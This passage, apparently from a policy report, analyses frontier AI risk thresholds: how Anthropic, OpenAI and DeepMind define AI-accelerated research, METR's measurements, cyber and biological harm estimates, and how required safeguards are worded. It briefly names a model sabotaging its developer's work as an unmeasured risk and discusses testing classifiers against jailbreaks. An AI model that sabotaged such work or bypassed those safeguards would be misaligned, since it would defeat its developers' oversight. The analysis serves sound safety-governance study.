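The lower level was the first to become hard to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company's risk report that month relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR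 also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before it could automate all of it.

Under Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), meeting either of two tests crosses the threshold for AI research. The first is the doubling test in the last row of the table. The second is whether models can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The policy has no threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher.

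### Why double the rate means 81-fold

The February 2026 wording could mean that AI doubled the speed of progress or that it doubled the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified the speed of progress and gave an example. If developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold a year. Doubling the speed of progress would fit two years of growth into one, for a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

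Doubling researchers' output would have a much smaller effect, because researchers improve algorithms but their output does not determine how many chips the company can buy. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress and compute grew as usual, the year's gain would be 3 × 3² = 27, or one and a half normal years of progress (9^1.5 = 27). To reach 81 with the same compute growth, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which normally takes three years.

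Even doubling the speed of algorithmic progress might take more than twice the output. Researchers with twice as many ideas would still have to share the same chips to test them, and they probably tried the best ideas first. If twice the output made algorithms improve only 1.5 times as fast, the gain would be 3 × 3^1.5 ≈ 16, or one and a quarter years of progress at the normal rate. This company would have crossed the February threshold under the productivity reading, but would be far short under the April wording.

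### When AI only offsets a slowdown

The April wording compared actual progress with the progress Anthropic would expect without AI. The company changed it in July because of a case raised in discussion, in which AI makes research much faster but overall progress stays constant or slows. This could happen if new ideas became harder to find while AI became better at finding them.

The table shows three invented cases, with progress in points per year on an agreed scale. The fastest sustained rate without AI was 10 points a year.

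| Case | Rate with AI | Expected rate without AI | Doubled under April wording? | Doubled under July wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 10 | 5 | Yes | No |
| The company buys many more chips | 20 | 18 | No | No |
| AI doubles the pace | 20 | 10 | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same even faster. If forces that slow progress are cancelling out AI's contribution, they might continue to do so, so there is no strong reason to expect acceleration. Anthropic also changed a second condition of the test, which previously required only that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" and now requires that this seem likely.

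The July wording is easier to apply when progress has not doubled compared with the past and the assessor does not expect it to, because the assessor then doesn't have to estimate what would have happened without AI. Its weakness is that a company in the first row has not crossed the threshold even though it relies on AI for half its progress. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown and then ended, progress could jump from 10 points a year to 20 with no change in the models. The test also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so the company could act before such a jump, but only if it foresaw it.

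Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The three wordings of 2026 came within five months. Each change responded to a gap that readers or staff had found by thinking about the text, not to a measurement that had gone wrong.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

In OpenAI's "AI self-improvement" category, a model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it causes a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of such an improvement is the step from its model o1 to o3, which it says would take four weeks at that speed.

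OpenAI's test of speed includes a fraction but no metric for "generational improvement". The step from o1 to o3 was large in mathematics and programming, so it is unclear whether a later model that improved more in biology and less in mathematics would count. A company could also measure the time between generations from the end of training, the first announcement or the public release, and with only four weeks between generations, a difference of two weeks could change the result. "Several months" might mean three or six.

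The two models named in the wording could serve as a scale if OpenAI had also named the tests for comparing them. An assessor could then measure the gap between o1 and o3 on a broad set of tests and check how quickly later models improved by the same amount. Because OpenAI has not named the tests, two honest assessors could choose different ones and disagree.

The test of speed also comes late, because research at five times the normal speed makes 15 months of progress in three months and 30 months of progress in six. OpenAI means the superhuman researcher to be an earlier sign, but doesn't specify which tasks such a system must do better than people, or how much better.

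Google DeepMind's threshold for acceleration applies once a developer has used a model to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Because the baseline is historical, an assessor can tell whether progress is faster without estimating what it would have been without AI. But the threshold gives no number, so "substantially" could mean 20 per cent faster or five times faster.

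### A common floor for the rate of progress

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that could fit all three companies' wordings: a model causes AI progress to run at least five times as fast as trend for at least three months. They derive it from the extra progress that each company's test allows. At Anthropic's double speed, a year brings one extra year of progress. At OpenAI's fivefold speed, three months bring 15 months of progress, so the extra progress is 12 months, also one year.

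Their progress measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Developers can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the old ones, so the index need not reach a ceiling. They set the baseline by fitting a trend line to a company's scores from a fixed past period, such as 2024, because a moving baseline could hide a steady acceleration.

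The test compares a company's latest frontier model with an earlier one released at least three months before:

*r* = (new score − old score) / (years between releases)

The company crosses the threshold if *r* is at least five times the baseline rate.

Anterola and colleagues tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so scores rose at a rate of about 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was about 16.4. The ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

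The researchers read the four scores from a chart. If each score could be off by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.4. That whole range is below a fivefold threshold, but it includes three, so the result would be uncertain if the threshold were threefold.

An outsider can repeat the calculation in minutes, which is an advantage over the companies' own tests. The floor also does not take into account what caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues argue that unusually fast progress may call for more safeguards whatever its cause, because the other dangers arrive sooner. They acknowledge that the test detects progress only after it has happened, and that a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold.

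Its larger weakness is that it depends only on speed, not on how long the speed lasts. A company that progressed at four times the normal rate for two years would make eight years of progress and never cross the threshold. It is equivalent to Anthropic's test for a three-month burst, but steady progress at double the normal rate would cross Anthropic's threshold while staying far below the floor. A better version would set the threshold at an amount of extra progress, such as one year gained over any period of 12 months or less, which would catch both the short burst and the steady doubling.

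### What time horizons can measure

To measure AI progress, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which tasks a model completes. The model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

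An assessor could use these figures to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold written as a task length. Until 2026 Anthropic's policy had an early checkpoint of this kind, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours, meaning that it completes about half the tasks of that length. The assessor would still have to decide whether half was enough.

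Estimates of longer horizons are much less certain. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, the horizon would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. The interval was wide because the model had nearly mastered METR's tasks at the time. METR also had few very long tasks, and had to guess how long a person would need for many of them.

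The doubling time is more dependable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a rule required safeguards at a horizon of 100 hours, models would reach that level from 27 hours in about seven months at the current pace. With an error of 2.3 either way, they might reach it in less than three months or take eleven. The doubling time would also be distorted if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

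A rule about the rate of progress could therefore use METR's data better than a rule about a particular horizon. Cotra puts the trend from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. The more recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months is about 3.3 a year, roughly 1.8 times as fast. That is close to twice the earlier rate, but the data cover mainly software tasks, and METR changed the set of tasks in between. The data also can't show whether AI, more chips or better training caused the change.

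### Has AI replaced the researchers?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the company's own models rated how much of it Claude had led.

The figure is good evidence that Anthropic had not crossed its threshold for full replacement in August, because people still led about three-quarters of the work. It is not conclusive, because the threshold concerns what models could do, and a company may give them less responsibility than they could handle. METR's November tests also suggest that models could not yet fully replace researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the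 evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But these tests covered public models, and a developer's unreleased models may be better.

The 26 per cent figure is not enough to determine whether AI has crossed a threshold defined by research speed. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be smaller, because people spend time supervising Claude, or larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

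Code output has the same problem. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products, but the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer researchers' productivity gains from the growth in Anthropic's code, using assumptions that some colleagues dispute. If coding takes half of a project's time and the other half cannot go any faster, even instant coding only doubles the number of projects a team can finish.

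### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

The most direct evidence on Anthropic's doubling test comes from an outside investigation by METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. All of these are well below the fivefold floor.

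The estimated ratio of 1.9 does not settle whether progress has doubled, because its interval includes two. The policy's wording adds further doubt, because it requires a comparison with the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models "in the absence of significant AI contributions". If AI was already helping a good deal in 2025, METR's baseline is too high and the true ratio is above 1.9. If progress was unusually fast for three generations within the baseline period, the ratio is below 1.9.

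The current policy also leaves unclear whose progress counts. It refers only to "the pace of AI progress", while the 2025 policy referred to the world's most capable model. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The July wording also requires progress to be double what it would have been without AI. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the current rate is 1.9, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9. The rate without AI would then be 1.18, and the current rate is about 1.6 times that. If AI's share of the acceleration stayed at 80 per cent, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to meet this requirement.

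In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra writes in a personal capacity and did not work on the investigation. The post also quotes the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, in which Anthropic states that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend if the test depends on what Anthropic expects. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. A company that sees its progress at 1.9 times the old rate and still rising has good reason to expect it to pass 2 times. But "may imminently meet" is a weaker claim than expecting to meet the threshold, and the policy does not specify how probable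 or how near the doubling must be.

Outsiders can do little to resolve this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason when the danger is acceleration itself, but the removals leave readers with little means of checking METR's conclusions.

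Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on a small difference in the estimated speedup. The public version said that AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

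No available measurement can separate 1.97 from 2, so if a duty begins at exactly 2, whoever interprets the evidence decides whether it applies. At present that is Anthropic. The company could reduce the problem by attaching lighter duties to lower rates, and its policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible". If one had been set at 1.5 times the old rate, METR's main estimate would probably have triggered it, but the estimate of 1.4 for all developers together would not have.

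## Can thresholds be set by risk instead of capability?

A company's obligations can depend on whether it sets a capability threshold at 1.5 times the normal rate of progress or at twice that rate, but the right threshold can't be determined from the capability alone. Koessler and colleagues would derive it from the amount of risk that a regulator, or failing that the company, has decided to accept. Analysts would estimate how capable a model would have to be to create that much risk, and set the threshold there.

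The analysts' step turns the formula for added harm around. If *L* is the most harm per year that the regulator will accept, *n* the number of attempts a year and *H* the harm from one success, then

largest acceptable rise in the chance of success = *L* / (*n* × *H*)

Suppose a regulator accepts 10 additional expected deaths a year from one kind of attack, five groups attempt it each year, and a success would kill 1,000 people. A model may then add at most 10 / (5 × 1,000), or 0.2 percentage points, to each attempt's chance of success. With 50 groups, the limit falls to 0.02 points. The threshold is now justified by an accepted level of harm, but calculating it requires the number of attackers, which nobody knows.

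For reasons like this, Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform a decision to release a model but not determine it. They think risk thresholds are promising only to the extent that the estimates can be made reliable. A company that released any model whose estimate fell just below the limit would be trusting a figure that might be wrong by a factor of ten, and would have an incentive to choose favourable assumptions. Over time, they want regulators to set the risk thresholds, and they want the estimates to inform release decisions directly.

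### A calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues carried out the analysts' step for cyberattacks. They modified the formula for added harm so that AI can also raise the number of attempts, applied it to each type of attack, and added up the results.

The baseline of $500 billion a year comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined British and American victim surveys with figures for security spending. Anterola and colleagues divide this sum among ten types of attack and assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would increase attempts by 2 to 20 per cent, depending on the type.

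| Type of attack | Harm per success | Attempts without AI × chance | Baseline harm | Extra attempts with AI × chance | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $10,000 | 80 million × 10% | $80bn | 16 million × 12% | $19.2bn |
| Simple malware | $20,000 | 20 million × 10% | $40bn | 3 million × 12% | $7.2bn |
| Business email fraud | $250,000 | 2 million × 17% | $85bn | 300,000 × 20% | $15bn |
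| Ransomware, smaller firms | $550,000 | 500,000 × 20% | $55bn | 50,000 × 30% | $8.25bn |
| Ransomware, large firms | $4 million | 50,000 × 50% | $100bn | 5,000 × 60% | $12bn |
| Data theft, large firms | $4 million | 25,000 × 50% | $50bn | 2,500 × 60% | $6bn |
| Four types of elite attack | $50 million to $10bn | About 3,300 × 10–20% | $90bn | About 160 × 1% or less | $0.25bn |
| Total | | | $500bn | | $67.9bn |

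Elite attacks, such as those on power grids, add little because the researchers assume that newcomers who try them nearly always fail.

They compare the total of $67.9 billion a year with $1 billion a year, a figure taken from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. To get down to that figure, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would give them. They estimate that releasing the weights for download would add $136 billion of harm a year, public access with safety filters $39 billion, access limited to vetted customers about $0.3 billion, and purely internal use almost nothing.

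### How much of the result holds up

The researchers acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own guesses. They chose the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion. The 60 per cent success rate against large firms comes from the British AI Security Institute's simulated network, which has no defenders. When they multiplied separate estimates for each phase of an attack on a large firm, they got 8.4 per cent, which would reduce the added harm from the two large-firm rows from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. They do not resolve the discrepancy.

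The table also counts only extra attempts. If existing criminals used the model too, and succeeded as often as the newcomers in the first six rows, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

The baseline has a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every other dollar figure scales with it. The added harm from public access could therefore range from $13.6 billion to $136 billion, and the permitted exposure from 7.4 per cent down to 0.74 per cent.

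Anterola and colleagues set the benefits of AI for defenders at zero, although a model that finds flaws can also help repair them. About 73 per cent of the added harm comes from the first four rows, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. Even if defensive AI cancelled all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain.

So the finding that public access exceeds $1 billion a year holds under all these changes, mainly because the limit is so low. One billion dollars is 0.2 per cent of the baseline, and any software that increased cybercrime by more than that would exceed the limit. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion. For GPT-5.5, using OpenAI's figure of two completions in ten attempts, they get $55.9 billion. A regulator who applied the limit would have to restrict all three models, however different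 their abilities.

Another weakness of the $1 billion figure is that SB 53 applies it to a single incident, while the calculation produces an annual total. The phishing row consists of 1.9 million successful attacks costing $10,000 each, so no single attack is close to catastrophic. Only two of the ten attack types average more than $1 billion of harm per success, and under the table's assumptions public access would add one such success about every 380 years. Attacks through software suppliers, which average $500 million, would add one about every three years, and some of those might exceed $1 billion. The researchers say they use the figure only as an order of magnitude. Still, someone worried about catastrophes could find these numbers reassuring even though they include a lot of ordinary crime.

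The finding about vetted customers depends on the researchers' assumption that vetting reduces exposure to about 0.5 per cent of its level under public access. They have no measurements to support this figure. If the true figure were a little over three times as high, vetted access would exceed the limit too.

The calculation can produce a capability threshold if it counts only the attacks on large firms. The added harm in those two rows is $30 billion times the model's success rate, so a limit of $1 billion a year corresponds to a success rate of 3.3 per cent. Testers would need to see 89 failures in a row to be 95 per cent confident that a model's success rate was below 3.3 per cent.

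Anterola and colleagues propose a simpler minimum, under which a model needs stronger safeguards once its completion rate on the simulated network is distinguishable from zero. Their reason is that no model had completed the attack before 2026, and they say the minimum would hold even if the dollar figures changed. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky attempt is not enough, but with the interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would have a 40 per cent chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50, so the result depends largely on the number of attempts.

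### Why biology gets no number

In biology, there is no data for any of the three quantities in the formula. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Analysts can correct a bad estimate of cybercrime when breach reports come in, but they have no record of such biological attacks to check their estimates against.

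Anterola and colleagues can still describe the structure of the problem by dividing an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplying the chances of success at each. AI already helps a great deal with planning, but they argue that this may not matter much while the practical stages remain very difficult.

That argument holds for the absolute change in the chance of success but not for the relative change. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of planning an attack properly and a one in 10,000 chance of completing everything else. If AI raises the first figure to 80 per cent, the overall chance quadruples from one in 50,000 to one in 12,500, though it rises by only 0.006 percentage points. Whether that matters depends on how many people attempt attacks and how many would die in a successful one, which are the missing numbers.

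The researchers therefore offer only a specification for a future threshold, which might require safeguards when a model doubles the overall chance of success, provided that the gains come at the practical stages. They found no test that measures this across a whole attack, has been validated by several organisations, and has not already been mastered by the best models. Anthropic's trials come closest. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the ratio of 2 that the company had set in advance as a signal. The trials were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so 1.97 may not differ meaningfully from 2.

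The difficult stages may also become easier as laboratory automation spreads. An attacker who can try several routes to completing a stage is more likely to succeed than one who has only a single route. If three independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 per cent.

### Expert judgement and Bayesian networks

Where data are missing, analysts can ask experts for estimates. In a Delphi study, for example, experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Anterola and colleagues want such a study for each stage of a biological attack. They would then simulate thousands of combinations of the answers to show how uncertain the overall estimate is.

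Jackson and colleagues propose combining expert opinion with other evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as the quality of AI-written malware, and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another. When new evidence about one variable arrives, a program updates the probabilities of the others. The network can represent links that the cyber table omits, such as criminals using passwords stolen in one attack to launch a ransomware attack. Analysts can also vary one input at a time to see which affects the result most and decide what to measure next.

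Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as if it were a set of past cases. Suppose experts put the chance that an attack succeeds at 30 per cent, and analysts give this estimate the weight of 10 cases, three of them successes. If 12 of 20 real attacks then succeed, the new estimate is (3 + 12) / (10 + 20), or 50 per cent. If the analysts had given the experts' estimate the weight of 100 cases, the new estimate would be (30 + 12) / (100 + 20), or 35 per cent. The network makes the choice of weight visible so others can challenge it, but it doesn't show which weight is right.

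Analysts have used these networks for ship collisions and chemical accidents, which are also rare. For AI, Jackson and colleagues expect validation to be difficult because no dataset of intolerable outcomes exists. They consider cybersecurity the most suitable field to begin with because it has the most incident data. Even there, industry reports may exaggerate threats to sell security products, and someone has to keep revising the network as attackers change their methods. In biology, a network would organise experts' guesses but could not replace the missing observations.

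### Why aviation and nuclear power can use numbers

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours was calculated rather than measured directly. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would take more than 300,000 years to fly a billion hours. The usual derivation starts from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Roughly a tenth of those were due to failures of the aircraft's systems, or about one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this severity and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion flight-hours for each.

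Engineers can then estimate whether a new design meets the limit by combining the failure rates of its parts. This works because the parts change slowly and manufacturers can test them in large numbers. The failure of a part such as a hydraulic pump also isn't deliberate, whereas a hacker would look for ways around the backup system.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that safety-critical industries judge risk within a specific intended use and against a stable baseline. A frontier model has countless uses, and its developer may replace it within months, so a risk estimate for one model may be of little help with its successor. Evidence on safeguards is also thin, because many are recent and some have no sustained record in real use.

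British nuclear regulation has a wide band between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risks, and such a band would suit uncertain estimates better than a single limit does. A common rule is that an operator whose risk falls in the band must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. In the cyber calculation, public access could be above the band and internal use below it. Vetted access, for which a threefold error changes the answer, could go in the band, where the developer would have to keep improving its safeguards without having to prove that the risk was below an exact figure.

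### How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Better data can show how large a risk is but not how much risk people should accept. Suppose analysts agree that one model creates a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, and that another will almost certainly cause 100 separate deaths a year. Each adds 100 expected deaths a year. Regulators could accept these estimates and still disagree about which models to allow. One might prohibit only the first model, because society could not recover from the attack. Another might treat the two alike, and a third might accept either if its medical benefits were large enough.

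The $1 billion limit in the cyber calculation is a value judgement of this kind, although it looks like a legal fact. California's legislators used the figure to define which incidents count as catastrophic, not to decide how much additional cybercrime the public should accept from each model every year. Anterola and colleagues also show the result for a $500 million limit, which halves the permitted exposure to about 0.7 per cent. Further measurement could not show which limit is right.

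Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally make this choice because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company. A developer that set its own limit would receive the income from a release while others bore much of the risk. Jackson and colleagues add that most people do not choose to be exposed to AI-enabled attacks and that public opinion can take a long time to change safety standards. They call defining intolerable risk a "societal, not statistical, challenge". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions proposals to involve the public, for instance through panels that represent several groups.

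In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds, and they meant to do so before the next summit, in France in February 2025, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues still found no authoritative set of thresholds that everyone accepted.

In the meantime, companies decide how much risk to accept, often without stating a figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a framework 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance if, like Google DeepMind's, it refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". The assessors point out that the company will operate with some tolerance anyway and should therefore state it. Elon Musk's company xAI did put a figure on severity, defining a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion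 of damage. But a risk threshold also needs a likelihood, and under this definition a company could accept a one in ten or a one in a million chance of such an event.

### The charge of unjustified confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticize the companies more broadly in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reviewed five frameworks dated from December 2023 to March 2025 and found that none stated how much risk would be acceptable after safeguards or described a process for estimating probabilities. The paper was written for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, though the series presents its authors' own views.

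Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies guard against a list of dangers and treat all others as negligible. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood risk should be assigned a larger uncertainty, and that leaving it out is justified only if an estimate shows it to be small. They also criticize the companies for making little allowance for tests that miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since adopted new versions of these commitments, but in January 2026 Jackson and colleagues still found that company thresholds for cyber risk generally lacked probabilities.

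A company could object that any number it published would be a guess. Collman and colleagues reply that a rough number is better than none, because a 20 per cent chance of disaster calls for a different decision than a 0.2 per cent chance. They would accept even a statement such as "5 per cent, through pathways we have not anticipated". Outsiders could then dispute the figure, which they cannot do when a company says only that the risk is acceptable. Collman and colleagues expect honest estimates to be alarmingly high, since they think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with current knowledge, but the same reasons for publishing estimates would apply if they were low.

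The cyber calculation supports them up to a point. Its inputs are rough, but they let readers see that the case for vetted access depends on an untested assumption about vetting. The total of $67.9 billion can mislead, however, because it is given to three digits despite a tenfold range in the baseline. It also covers only ten types of attack, so any type the researchers did not think of counts as zero. A company under pressure to stay below a limit could also reach almost any answer by adjusting the assumed effect of its own safeguards. Collman and colleagues suggest that companies publish their estimates, or at least show them to auditors and regulators with the skill to find faults and the power to stop the work.

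## How exactly can the required safeguards be stated?

Once a model has crossed a threshold, a rule can require its developer to take a specific measure, such as "screen every request about viruses with a classifier". It can instead require a result, such as "no novice may obtain a working procedure from the model", or a process, such as "list the ways people could misuse the model, choose safeguards, record the reasons and review them every six months".

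Company documents contain all three kinds. Anthropic published lists of the cyber requests that Claude Fable 5's classifiers should block, including help with ransomware, and those they should allow, such as debugging. The classifiers also block many harmless requests close to the boundary, as what Anthropic calls a "safety margin". OpenAI prescribes a result when it promises not to deploy a model at its High level until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the Critical level, the same condition applies during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly describes a process and draws on standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. The EU's Code of Practice takes a similar approach.

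An outsider can easily check whether a developer has installed a prescribed measure, such as a classifier, but the measure may not remove the danger. A prescribed result is closer to what the public wants, but nobody can check whether a risk has been "sufficiently minimized" without a way to measure what remains. If the rule prescribes a process, an inspector can confirm that the developer took each step and still not know whether the model is safe. Anthropic commissions such a review about once a year, and its policy states that the reviewer will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

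### When each kind of rule works

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that the choice of regulatory approach depends on whether a regulator can measure results at a reasonable cost and whether firms are similar enough for one measure to suit them all.

| | Firms are alike | Firms differ |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Prescribe the measure or the result | Prescribe the result |
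| Results are hard to measure | Prescribe the measure | Prescribe a process |

Food safety is one of their examples of the last case. Inspectors cannot test every piece of food for bacteria, and a slaughterhouse has different hazards from a fish-processing plant. American regulators therefore require each plant to work out where its food could become contaminated and to control and monitor those points.

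Frontier AI seems to belong in the same cell of the table. Catastrophes are too rare for a regulator to count, and developers differ in at least one important way, since a company that publishes its model's weights cannot make every user's copy run behind a classifier. Safeguards against the most severe risks are also new. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) calls them "nascent" and documents their known limitations. The table does not cover differences over time within a single company, where a measure that suits this year's model may not suit next year's.

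The best kind of rule can depend on the safeguard. Companies that keep their model weights private face much the same problem in protecting them from theft, so a regulator could prescribe many of the security measures. Testers can attack a classifier and record how often it fails, so a rule could prescribe the result it must achieve. Nobody has a dependable way to measure whether a model would sabotage its developer's work, so a rule may at best be able to require a process for that risk.

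Even a measurable result needs careful wording. Suppose a rule requires classifiers to stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and an attacker needs answers to 20 of them. If each request has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, almost no attacker will get all 20 answers on the first try. But the classifiers would also meet the rule if 1 per cent of attackers had a method that always worked and the rest were always blocked. Out of 10,000 attackers, 100 would get everything they wanted. A better rule would limit how easily an attacker can find a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards) that works on many requests.

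A drafter could require, for example, that hired testers find no such jailbreak in 3,000 hours. If they would find one on average every *T* hours, the chance of finding none in that time is

P(none) = e^(−3000/*T*)

The chance of passing falls to 5 per cent when *T*, the average time testers need to find a jailbreak, is about 1,000 hours. If a model passes, its developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that testers as skilled as those in the test would need at least 1,000 hours on average to find one. The rule is exact, but a model that passes could still be vulnerable to a small, determined team, since ten people working 40 hours a week would spend 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks.

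### Anthropic's move from lists to arguments

Anthropic began by prescribing measures. Its September 2023 policy set out "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level was to have a list of controls, and Anthropic could not deploy a model that reached the next level until that level's controls were in place.

Anthropic loosened the lists in stages. In October 2024 it stopped listing the technical safeguards for its third level, ASL-3, and instead specified the standard they had to meet. A model for general release still had to withstand intensive attacks by testers, while access controls and monitoring were enough for internal use and trusted customers. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before its models reached the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities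 do not naturally come in groups that match the levels.

In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft of the model's weights by sophisticated insiders or by insiders working under a state's control. It reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to allow than a theft. But one employee who stole and published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model. Outsiders could see and criticise the change only because the standard specified which attackers it covered.

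Since February 2026, Anthropic has used the levels only to describe safeguards it already has. It found a list of controls "overly rigid" for future models, so it now sets out what a developer should be able to argue.

| Threshold | Whose actions the argument must cover | What the developer should show | What this will probably require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Using or stealing the model will not make them significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm | Safeguards that are hard to bypass reliably; precautions against opportunistic theft |
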